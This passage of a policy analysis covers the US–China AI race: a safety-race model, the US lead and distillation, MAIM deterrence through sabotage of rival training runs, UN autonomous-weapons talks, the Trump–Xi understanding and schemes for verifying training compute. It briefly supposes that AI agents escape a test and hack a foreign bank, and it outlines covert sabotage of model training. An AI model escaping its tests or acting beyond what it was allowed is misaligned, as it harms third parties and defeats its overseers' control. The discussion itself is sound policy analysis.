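Each team has a capability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, *µ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of *c* − *s* wins, so a team can make up for lower capability by taking fewer precautions. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and causes a disaster otherwise. The teams' enmity, *e*, ranges from 0, where they don't mind who wins, to 1, where they see a rival's success as being as bad as a disaster.

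If the *n* teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, the chance of disaster is 1 − *µ*/(*en*), as long as *µ* is smaller than *en*. If every team knows every capability, the chance is 1 − *µ*/(*e*(*n* + 1)) for *µ* up to *e*. With both enmity and *µ* set at 1, the formulas give these results:

| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% |
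| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% |

More teams mean more danger, whether the teams know nothing or everything, but enmity matters even more. Halving enmity lowers the risk with two teams from 50% to zero when they know nothing, and from 67% to about 42% when they know everything.

Surprisingly, information about rivals' capabilities makes the race more dangerous. A leader who knows that the runner-up is close behind has to cut precautions to stay ahead. When everyone's capability is public, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by the enmity. At full enmity, that level is 50% with a lead of 0.5 and only 10% with a lead of 0.1.

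Nobody has measured *µ* or *e* for real AI companies, so the percentages are not forecasts. The teams in the model also cannot make agreements, and Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy can make trust harder to build. A company may become more reckless if it knows a rival is close, but less reckless if it knows the rival has kept a promise.

In the model's terms, China and the United States also each have more than one racer. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin, of the Asia Society, counts about 10 or 12 Chinese models near the frontier. A deal between the two governments would reduce the number of racers to two only if each could control its own companies.

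### How large is the American lead?

In Armstrong's model, a clear lead lets the winner be careful, and Amodei likewise wants to use part of the American lead for safety. In November, Michael estimated that lead at six months to a year, the same range he had given senators in May. He has not published how he arrived at the estimate.

An independent measurement suggests that the lead has shrunk. Stanford's 2026 *AI Index* compares the best American and Chinese models on Arena, a leaderboard on which people choose between two models' answers. Elbaum (2026) reports in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away* that the gap fell from 17% in 2023 to 2.7%. Graylin similarly puts Chinese models within 2% or 3% of American ones on benchmarks, although he estimates that the United States spends over $1 trillion a year on AI and China only $50–80 billion.

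These percentages cannot be reliably converted into months, because users can like two models about equally even when one is much better at long, difficult tasks. Public leaderboards also leave out models that companies have not released, such as Anthropic's Mythos in the spring. Michael's estimate and Stanford's figure could therefore both be right.

The gap is narrowing partly because of distillation, in which Chinese developers train their models on the output of American ones without needing access to their code or weights. Elbaum cites Stanford researchers who in 2023 spent $600 to produce a model that could follow instructions, compared with the $82,000 it had cost to train the Llama model they worked from. Chip export controls are less effective against distillation because it needs much less computing power.

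A company that only copies another's model will tend to stay behind it, but can stay close at low cost. The leader therefore pays for most of the discoveries and keeps their benefits only briefly. Elbaum suggests that the Pentagon station staff inside AI companies and get new models before the public does. That would lengthen the military's head start, since Chinese developers could not query the models until they were released. But companies would wait longer for revenue, and the proposal would not address models that China develops independently.

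Graylin says a Chinese food delivery company trained a very large model entirely on 50,000 Huawei chips, and he thinks the model is only a few months behind American ones. If he is right, export controls are delaying Chinese AI less than their supporters expect. He does not say how much the company learned from other firms' models.

Many Chinese companies publish their models' weights, so anyone can download and change them. Developers have made about 200,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen, according to Graylin. Publishing the weights lets researchers around the world help Chinese companies, and lets American companies study the results. It also makes restraint harder to enforce, because no government can recall a model that thousands of people have copied.

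### Does it matter who gets there first?

A lead of six months is worth having only if being first brings a lasting advantage. Michael Horowitz, the former Pentagon official, argued in his book *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that armed forces benefit from an innovation when they can afford it and reorganise around it. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding made a similar argument about whole economies in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He found that countries rose by spreading technologies such as electricity across many industries, which depended more on having many trained engineers than on inventing the technology first.

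Scharre's account of the industrial revolution fits this. Between 1830 and 1890, output per person more than doubled in Britain and Germany but grew by only 7% in Russia, which was slow to industrialise. He told Rodriguez that the same holds in war, where finding the best way to use a tank or an aircraft matters more than having it first.

China appears to be acting on this idea. Graylin says China's "AI Plus" plan aims to bring AI to 70% of industry within four or five years and 90% within nine or ten. Tess deBlanc-Knowles of the Atlantic Council thinks China is better than the United States at directing and encouraging such adoption.

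If adoption takes a decade, a six-month delay in getting the next model matters little. This weakens the case for racing to build better models but strengthens the case for training troops, fixing data and buying computing power.

Hendrycks and colleagues think AI could differ from electricity because it may take over AI research. Thousands of copies of an AI researcher, each working perhaps 100 times as fast as a person, might compress a decade of progress into a year. At that speed, a country that automated AI research six to twelve months before its rival could gain five to ten years' worth of ordinary progress in that time. It might then find a way to track every enemy submarine or shut down an enemy's power grid.

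Graylin doubts this because any model, however intelligent, needs data and physical experiments to discover anything new about the world, and those take time. This is a good argument against instant dominance in submarines or missiles, which someone has to build and test. It is less convincing for hacking, where a model can test its ideas on software within seconds. A state that finds a flaw first can exploit it until the other side repairs it, so a lead of a few months may matter in hacking even if adoption decides the outcome in most other areas.

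### Could the threat of sabotage hold everyone back?

Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is Google's former chief executive, and Alexandr Wang founded Scale AI, a company that works with the Pentagon. They reject a voluntary moratorium because armed forces want the capabilities that are supposed to trigger it. They also reject an American crash programme to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work), because they think China would not wait for the United States to succeed or lose control.

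"Superintelligence Strategy" predicts that rivals would sabotage any government's bid for dominance through AI. It calls this "mutual assured AI malfunction", or MAIM, after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction", in which neither superpower could attack without being destroyed in return. A government might not attempt such a bid if it knew its rivals could wreck it.

Rivals could start by spying on developers' phones and office messages, then move to covert sabotage, using hackers or insiders to damage a model during training. They could then escalate to open cyberattacks on a data centre's cooling or power supply, then to missile strikes on the data centre, and finally to a wider conflict. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles would probably be unnecessary. They also doubt that a state could protect its project by building underground, which would take three to five times as long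 as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars.

Sabotage would make racing less attractive even to someone who sees no risk of losing control. In the prisoner's dilemma above, a country that raced alone scored 8. If sabotage stopped half of these attempts, and a failed attempt scored 3, racing alone would score 5.5 on average, which is less than the 6 for mutual restraint. But this calculation leaves out the possibility that the sabotage starts a war.

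The threat works only if each side can see and damage the other's projects, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) points out. Satellites can show where large data centres are, but not what their computers are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues propose inspections, possibly by AI systems that would report only whether a site was following the rules. They also want governments to agree on which projects are acceptable and to build large data centres far from cities.

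A nuclear explosion is also a much clearer signal than progress in AI. Under mutual assured destruction, a state retaliates after a nuclear attack, but under MAIM it would have to act before its rival succeeded, based on an estimate of how close the rival was. If it acted too late, the threat would have failed, and if too early, it might attack an ordinary business.

Training runs often fail on their own, which Hendrycks and colleagues count as an advantage for covert sabotage because it would help hide an attack. But a government whose training run failed because of an ordinary bug might blame a rival and retaliate.

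The historical examples in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* are only partly encouraging. They include Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear work and American cyberattacks on the Iranian and North Korean programmes. None of those targets could retaliate with a nuclear arsenal comparable to China's or America's, and North Korea still acquired nuclear weapons.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) broadly favours deterrence because it would slow both sides at once. But the paper warns that frontier projects may become very resistant to hacking and other sabotage. That would leave a missile strike as the only threat, which the paper calls "a dangerously unstable situation".

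Companies already have good reasons to improve their security. Amodei wants them to protect their models from theft, and better defences would also keep terrorists out. Hendrycks and colleagues want security strong enough to stop terrorists and disloyal employees, but they think keeping out a superpower is implausible and that trying would increase the risk of conflict. An American company would find that advice hard to follow, because the same hackers who might one day sabotage a dangerous project could steal its models in the meantime.

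## What China and US allies want, and whether limits can be agreed and checked

Governments would have less reason to plan sabotage if they could agree on limits and check that everyone kept them. Within a few days in November 2026, Trump and Xi reportedly agreed that people should stay involved in military decisions, and the parties to a UN weapons convention gave themselves two more years to write rules for autonomous weapons. Neither agreement yet requires any country to change a weapon.

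### Chinese plans and Chinese doubts

Chinese strategists describe three stages of military modernisation: mechanisation, "informatisation" (linking units through sensors and networks) and "intelligentisation" (building AI into weapons, planning and command). The government wrote in its 2019 defence white paper that intelligent warfare was "on the horizon". Xi told the Communist Party's congress in 2022 that China would speed up development of unmanned, intelligent combat capabilities. The armed forces appear to be acting on this, judging by the AI contracts CSET counted.

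In 2024 Sam Bresnick of CSET reviewed dozens of articles in Chinese-language journals and found that Chinese defence experts also worried about poor data, weak testing and systems that commanders could not understand well enough to trust. China has not fought a major war since 1979, so it has little combat data of its own. The articles do not set policy, and experts who point out weaknesses may want money to fix them. Still, American supporters of testing have much the same worries, and the articles are evidence against the idea that China will field any system that works once.

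China's formal position on autonomous weapons would forbid very little. In a 2022 paper for the UN talks, China called a weapon unacceptable if it was lethal, ran without any human control, could not be stopped, killed indiscriminately, and taught itself new abilities beyond what people expected. If a weapon must meet all five criteria to be unacceptable, the definition covers only weapons that no military would have good reason to want. China would accept highly autonomous weapons that stay under human control.

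At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, China's delegate supported further rules on emerging technologies but did not say whether they should be binding, according to an automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. A Japanese account reports that China abstained in October on a UN resolution calling for negotiations (日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026)).

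### Beijing's answer to the slowdown calls

Two days after Dario Amodei called for pacing, a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry about proposals to slow frontier AI and fears of a Chinese lead. Spokesman Guo Jiakun replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, according to Mint's *AI development pace debate grows*. The state-backed Global Times accused Amodei of trying to hold China back and preserve an American monopoly.

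Amodei had made that accusation easy by combining a plan to pace AI development with tighter chip controls on China, including a crackdown on smuggling and on remote access to data centres abroad. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that China's commerce ministry also criticised his essay. A Chinese official could fear losing control of AI and still reject a plan designed to keep China behind, so these replies are weak evidence of how Beijing would respond to a slowdown that bound both countries equally.

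The evidence from early December is stronger. Gao Wen, a member of China's national advisory committee on AI, told a forum in Hong Kong that "development is paramount" and that China should not restrict it "because of one concern or another" (South China Morning Post, cited in Faisal 2026, *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*). He wanted regulators to make AI trustworthy rather than hold it back. Gao advises the government and does not speak for it, but he objected to restrictions on development, whoever proposed them.

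Chinese authorities worry about AI at home. Mint reports that the cyberspace regulator's updated safety framework recommends watching for AI progress that exceeds people's ability to control it. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, has warned that misuse could endanger political security and critical infrastructure. According to *Китай отговори*, a Bulgarian report from Vesti.bg, Chinese leaders treat domestic regulation and international competition as separate matters. The Trump administration does something similar by tightening its control over American models while refusing to slow their development.

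### Britain, NATO, the Netherlands and Japan

Like the Pentagon, the British armed forces want to adopt AI quickly. In 2025 the government promised more than £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" that would connect sensors to weapons by 2027. The Ministry of Defence's written policy on human control is stricter than the Pentagon's. The British policy, published in 2022, rejects weapons that identify, select and attack targets without "context-appropriate human involvement", whereas the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09 requires that people be able to exercise "appropriate" judgment. What counts as appropriate depends on the circumstances under both policies, and many weapons would probably satisfy both.

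Britain and the United States differ more clearly in what they will sign. Britain joined a declaration on military AI in February 2026 that the United States turned down. But Britain has not pressed for a treaty. At the September meeting, the British delegate wanted the next stage of the UN talks to command "broad support", while the Austrian delegate asked for negotiations on a binding protocol.

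NATO adopted six principles for military AI in 2021, covering lawfulness, responsibility, explainability, reliability, governability and bias. They closely follow the five that the Pentagon adopted the year before. NATO can also buy AI quickly, as it did in 2025 when it acquired its own version of the Maven Smart System about six months after setting out its requirements. Because the alliance decides by consensus, it cannot adopt a stricter policy than Washington will accept, so members that want a stricter one have to act outside it. Belgium did so in November 2026, when it joined six other countries in proposing a treaty negotiation that the United States opposed.

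The Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, told Reuters that Russia and China were "moving very fast", which made it urgent both to develop AI and to work on its responsible use, according to The Straits Times' *US, China opt out of joint declaration on use of AI*. Hegseth shares the fear of falling behind but concludes that delay is worse than imperfect alignment.

Japan's position is closer to Washington's. In a 2024 submission to the UN, it said it had no intention of developing lethal weapons that operate with no human involvement, but it wanted "effective rules" rather than legally binding ones. 日本時事新聞 defends this policy by arguing that a treaty without China, Russia, North Korea and the United States would bind Japan without restricting its neighbours' weapons. A treaty supporter could answer that rules acceptable to all four may achieve little.

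Allies' public statements on frontier models in general support both adoption and protection. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), dated 10 November, calls AI an unprecedented driver of progress, but says that no state, company or international organisation can manage all its risks alone. Days later, Britain, Japan, South Korea and Australia were among the countries that joined the United States in a declaration against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of sensitive technology (Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*). These governments want safer AI and fewer leaks, which is not the same as asking companies to slow down.

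### What the agreements require

| Agreement | United States | China | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Political declaration on military AI, 2023 | Led it | Did not join | None |
| Biden–Xi statement, November 2024 | Joined | Joined | None |
| Summit declaration in Spain, February 2026 | Did not sign | Did not sign | None |
| Dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Joined | Joined | No treaty |
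| Trump–Xi understanding, November 2026 | Announced it | Agreed, by the American account | No published text |
| UN mandate on autonomous weapons, November 2026 | Joined the consensus | Joined the consensus | A duty to keep talking |

The State Department launched the 2023 declaration, and more than 50 countries eventually endorsed it. They promised to have senior officials oversee the most consequential uses of AI, test systems throughout their service, train users to resist automation bias, and keep the ability to switch a system off. No country has to report what it has done, and nobody judges whether it is enough. The declaration required little change from the United States because it largely repeated Pentagon policy. The final version dropped an earlier draft's commitment to human control over nuclear decisions.

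Biden and Xi affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people must keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments published the commitment, so each can cite it to the other. But it is narrow, because it doesn't cover the warning and planning software that could shape a president's choice. It is also a statement by two leaders, and Biden has since left office.

In February 2026, 85 countries attended a summit on responsible military AI in A Coruña, Spain, but only 35 signed its 20 principles. The signatories included Britain, France, Germany, Canada, the Netherlands, South Korea and Ukraine. They affirmed human responsibility for AI-powered weapons and encouraged clear chains of command, risk assessments, testing and training. They agreed to exchange information about national oversight only "where consistent with national security", which lets each country decide what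 to withhold.

About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed a vaguer blueprint in Seoul in 2024. Delegates blamed the lower number in Spain on strained relations between Washington and Europe, and Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who advised on the process, said some countries were uncomfortable with more concrete policies. Support fell as soon as the text became more specific, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes that voluntary principles will gradually become rules.

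The channel that Washington announced on 25 September 2026, after Trump and Xi met, has the more modest purpose of letting the two governments contact each other about AI incidents. It sits alongside a regular dialogue that the Americans call the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and the Chinese call the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". If an American company's agents escaped a test and broke into a Chinese bank, Beijing would need to know quickly whether it was under attack. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1971 to notify each other of nuclear accidents. Such an agreement needs no inspectors, since the side that caused the accident usually gains by explaining it. But there seems to be no public list of the AI incidents that either side must report.

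### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The UN talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and restricts weapons through separate protocols. From 2024 to 2026, a group of government experts was asked to draft "elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (UNODA (2025)). The group agreed on the elements on 4 September 2026, and the convention's review conference endorsed them in November.

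The experts describe lethal autonomous weapons much as the Pentagon does, and exclude cases where the person planning or carrying out the attack has chosen the specific target and time. Maven, which proposes targets to people, would therefore fall outside the rules even if they became law.

States should keep weapons that do qualify under a responsible human command, restrict what kinds of target they attack and where and for how long they operate, and be able to stop them where feasible. States should also guard against biased data and automation bias, and may not shift responsibility to a machine. The Pentagon could accept most of this fairly easily, since Directive 3000.09 already limits the time and area of an attack.

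The Red Cross objected that the experts had mostly restated existing law and had agreed on no new prohibition. It wants bans on autonomous weapons that target people and on weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict. The second ban had wide support but was left out of the final text. Austria's delegate complained in September that a few delegations had forced important deletions at the last minute.

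In November, states disagreed mainly over whether the next text should be legally binding. The United States proposed a non-binding text, with a first version by the end of 2029. It argued that governments could implement such a text without waiting for ratification and revise it as technology changed, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Belgium, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a draft protocol within a year. Russia also saw no convincing case for new restrictions and wanted each state to choose its own form of human control. The United States and Russia both argue that autonomy can reduce harm to civilians, but neither has published evidence that would settle the question.

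The conference ended before dawn on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will "elaborate" an instrument by 2028, meeting for ten days a year, and will recommend whether it should be binding. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding instrument was still possible. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) quotes the AI researcher Max Tegmark complaining that states would be talking "for the 14th year".

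Nakamitsu has a point, because the previous group could only list what an agreement might contain, and this one is to write the text. But the convention works by consensus, so a single country could still block a protocol in 2028. Majorities count for more in the UN General Assembly, where a committee voted 163 to 5 in October, with nine abstentions, in favor of moving to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against. Fewer countries backed what campaigners really wanted, which was binding rules on a short timetable. Geo News' *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) puts the number at around 100.

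Supporters could move the treaty outside the convention and adopt it by majority vote, so that the United States and Russia could not block it. But the main builders of these weapons would then have no duty to follow it.

### What Trump and Xi agreed

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the administration's term for AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* also quotes him saying no "major military operation" should be launched without human involvement.

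The first of these promises covers every decision, while the second covers only the decision to start a major operation, which no government is known to have handed to a machine. The first presumably includes an interceptor's choice of which missile to hit, which a person would have no time to take part in. A drone that chose its own targets on the third day of a war would break the first promise but not the second. "Involved" could also mean anything from approving each strike to watching a screen.

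Bessent was not alone in raising the subject. Trump spoke the same day of "joint guardrails", and later of "moderate regulations for safety purposes". But the White House did not respond to a request for more detail (Frudd 2026, *Bessent*), and Bessent left it unclear whether the two sides had agreed on a written mechanism or a schedule for further talks (Fakti.bg, *Trump and Xi agree on human control over military AI*). On 28 November, Udinmwen (2026) still reported in the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side had explained how this would work. By early December, neither a joint text nor a Chinese account confirming Bessent's wording seems to have appeared.

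For now the 2024 statement is firmer than the understanding, though it covers much less. Bessent treated the understanding as separate from the AI race, which he said the United States must keep leading. That separation may have made agreement possible, since neither leader had to give up a model, a chip or a weapon.

### Counting missiles and inspecting software

Arms control has worked best with things that inspectors can count. New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could look at the front of a missile and count its warheads. Adding warheads takes equipment, time and trained crews, so the count from one visit was still useful evidence in the following weeks.

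A drone that needs its operator's approval before each attack may have the same body, camera and processor as one that does not. The only difference could be a single setting that a technician could change after the inspectors left. Inspecting the code might not help, because nobody can read a neural network's weights as rules. A rival who could study the weights might also learn how to fool the weapon, so armed forces have a legitimate reason to refuse access.

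Training a frontier model is more visible. A treaty could, for example, require governments to declare any training run above 10²⁶ calculations, a threshold used in President Biden's 2023 order on AI. An Nvidia H100 chip running at 40% of its peak speed does about 4 × 10¹⁴ calculations a second. Finishing a run of that size in 90 days would take roughly 32,000 such chips and, with cooling and other equipment, about 45 megawatts, enough for more than 35,000 average American homes. Few organisations can assemble that much hardware without suppliers, power companies or foreign intelligence agencies noticing.

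But a data centre can use the same chips to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to tell the difference. Chips would occasionally store a digital fingerprint of the model they were working on, and the developer would keep a record of its training. Inspectors would sample some chips, read the fingerprints, and repeat small parts of the training to check the record, without having to take the whole model away.

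Inspectors would also have to know where the chips are, but they would not have to check every one. If a country registered a million chips and secretly moved 32,000 elsewhere, inspectors who asked to see 100 chosen at random from the register would have about a 96% chance of finding at least one missing.

That only works for chips on the register. China makes its own chips, so registration would have to begin at the factory in both countries. The threshold would also become outdated. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halved about every eight months. If that continued, a model that took 32,000 chips to train would take about 4,000 two years later, which a government could hide more easily. Developers can also split a training run across several sites, or use distillation to copy much of another model's ability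 with relatively little computing power.

### A record of who gave the order

A limit on training would not affect the models that armed forces already have. US forces used a finished model in Iran and could keep using it for years even if all new training stopped. Someone who mainly objects to machines choosing human targets therefore needs a different kind of check.

In 2013, the physicists Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested a way to check whether a human had ordered a weapon's attack. The weapon would keep a sealed record of what its operator saw and ordered before each attack. Its owner would send a digital fingerprint of the record to an international body but keep the record itself. If someone later accused the owner of letting the weapon act alone, investigators could ask for the record of that attack and compare it with the fingerprint. The owner would not have to reveal its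 other operations, and could not rewrite the record without changing the fingerprint.

A government could still refuse to hand the record over, or build some weapons without a recorder. The record would also prove only that somebody pressed a button. A reviewer who trusts the machine too much leaves the same entry as one who has checked the target, although the times might reveal some of these cases. If one officer approved 400 targets three seconds apart, investigators would know he had not checked them carefully.

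### Can limits work without inspectors?

Sceptics can point to the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, which has no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it and then secretly expanded its germ warfare programme. A country that kept its promise on AI while its rival cheated might discover the cheating only in a war. Better inspections would reduce that danger but would also expose military and commercial secrets, and neither Washington nor Beijing has offered to open its data centres. Trump said after the Shenzhen summit that he was open to reasonable rules, but not if they would "destroy trillions of dollars of value".

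The case against unverified promises is weaker where cheating brings little advantage. In 1995 a protocol to the same UN convention banned lasers designed to blind people, which no army had yet used. The protocol has 111 parties and no inspection system, and blinding lasers have not become a normal weapon. Armies had other ways to disable an enemy and did not want their own soldiers blinded.

Human control over a nuclear launch is probably a promise of this kind, because neither leader wants a machine to make that decision for him. The Shenzhen understanding could be another if it covers only the decision to begin a major operation. Ordinary targeting is different because both armed forces want AI's speed there, and a commander who waits for a person to look at each target can't be sure the other side is doing the same.
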